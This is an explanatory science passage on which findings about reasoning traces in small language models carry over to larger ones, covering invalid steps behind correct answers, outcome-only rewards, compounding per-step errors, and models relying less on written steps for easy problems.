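Every researcher Quanta interviewed agreed that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the latest systems. Some conclusions do carry over, depending on the form of the claim.

Small maze models that give correct plans after invalid traces show that a correct answer does not guarantee valid steps. A larger model might produce fewer such cases, but the counterexample would still stand. Arguments about the training method also hold at any model size, because a reward that depends only on the answer gives the same score to a trace that supports the answer and one that does not.

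Claims about what models can never do generalize poorly from one model to another. Mannem and colleagues argue that three properties of a puzzle limit what models of this general kind can learn: how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are available, and how quickly solutions grow. Their own models solved no River Crossing puzzles, but Gemini 2.5 Pro found solutions of nearly 200 trips, so the limit came from their two tiny models and the examples those models learned from.

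A small model's share of invalid traces is a bad estimate of a large model's share, especially on long problems, because small differences in accuracy per step compound. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that larger models completed far more steps than small ones, even when the small models' accuracy on a single step was nearly perfect.

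Findings that account for difficulty are more likely to hold across model sizes. On the addition problems used by Lanham and colleagues, models of every size relied less on their written steps when the sums were easier. A larger model probably also relies less on its steps for other questions that are easy for it. A small model can solve many of those questions only by writing out the steps, so the two models may use the same trace in different ways.
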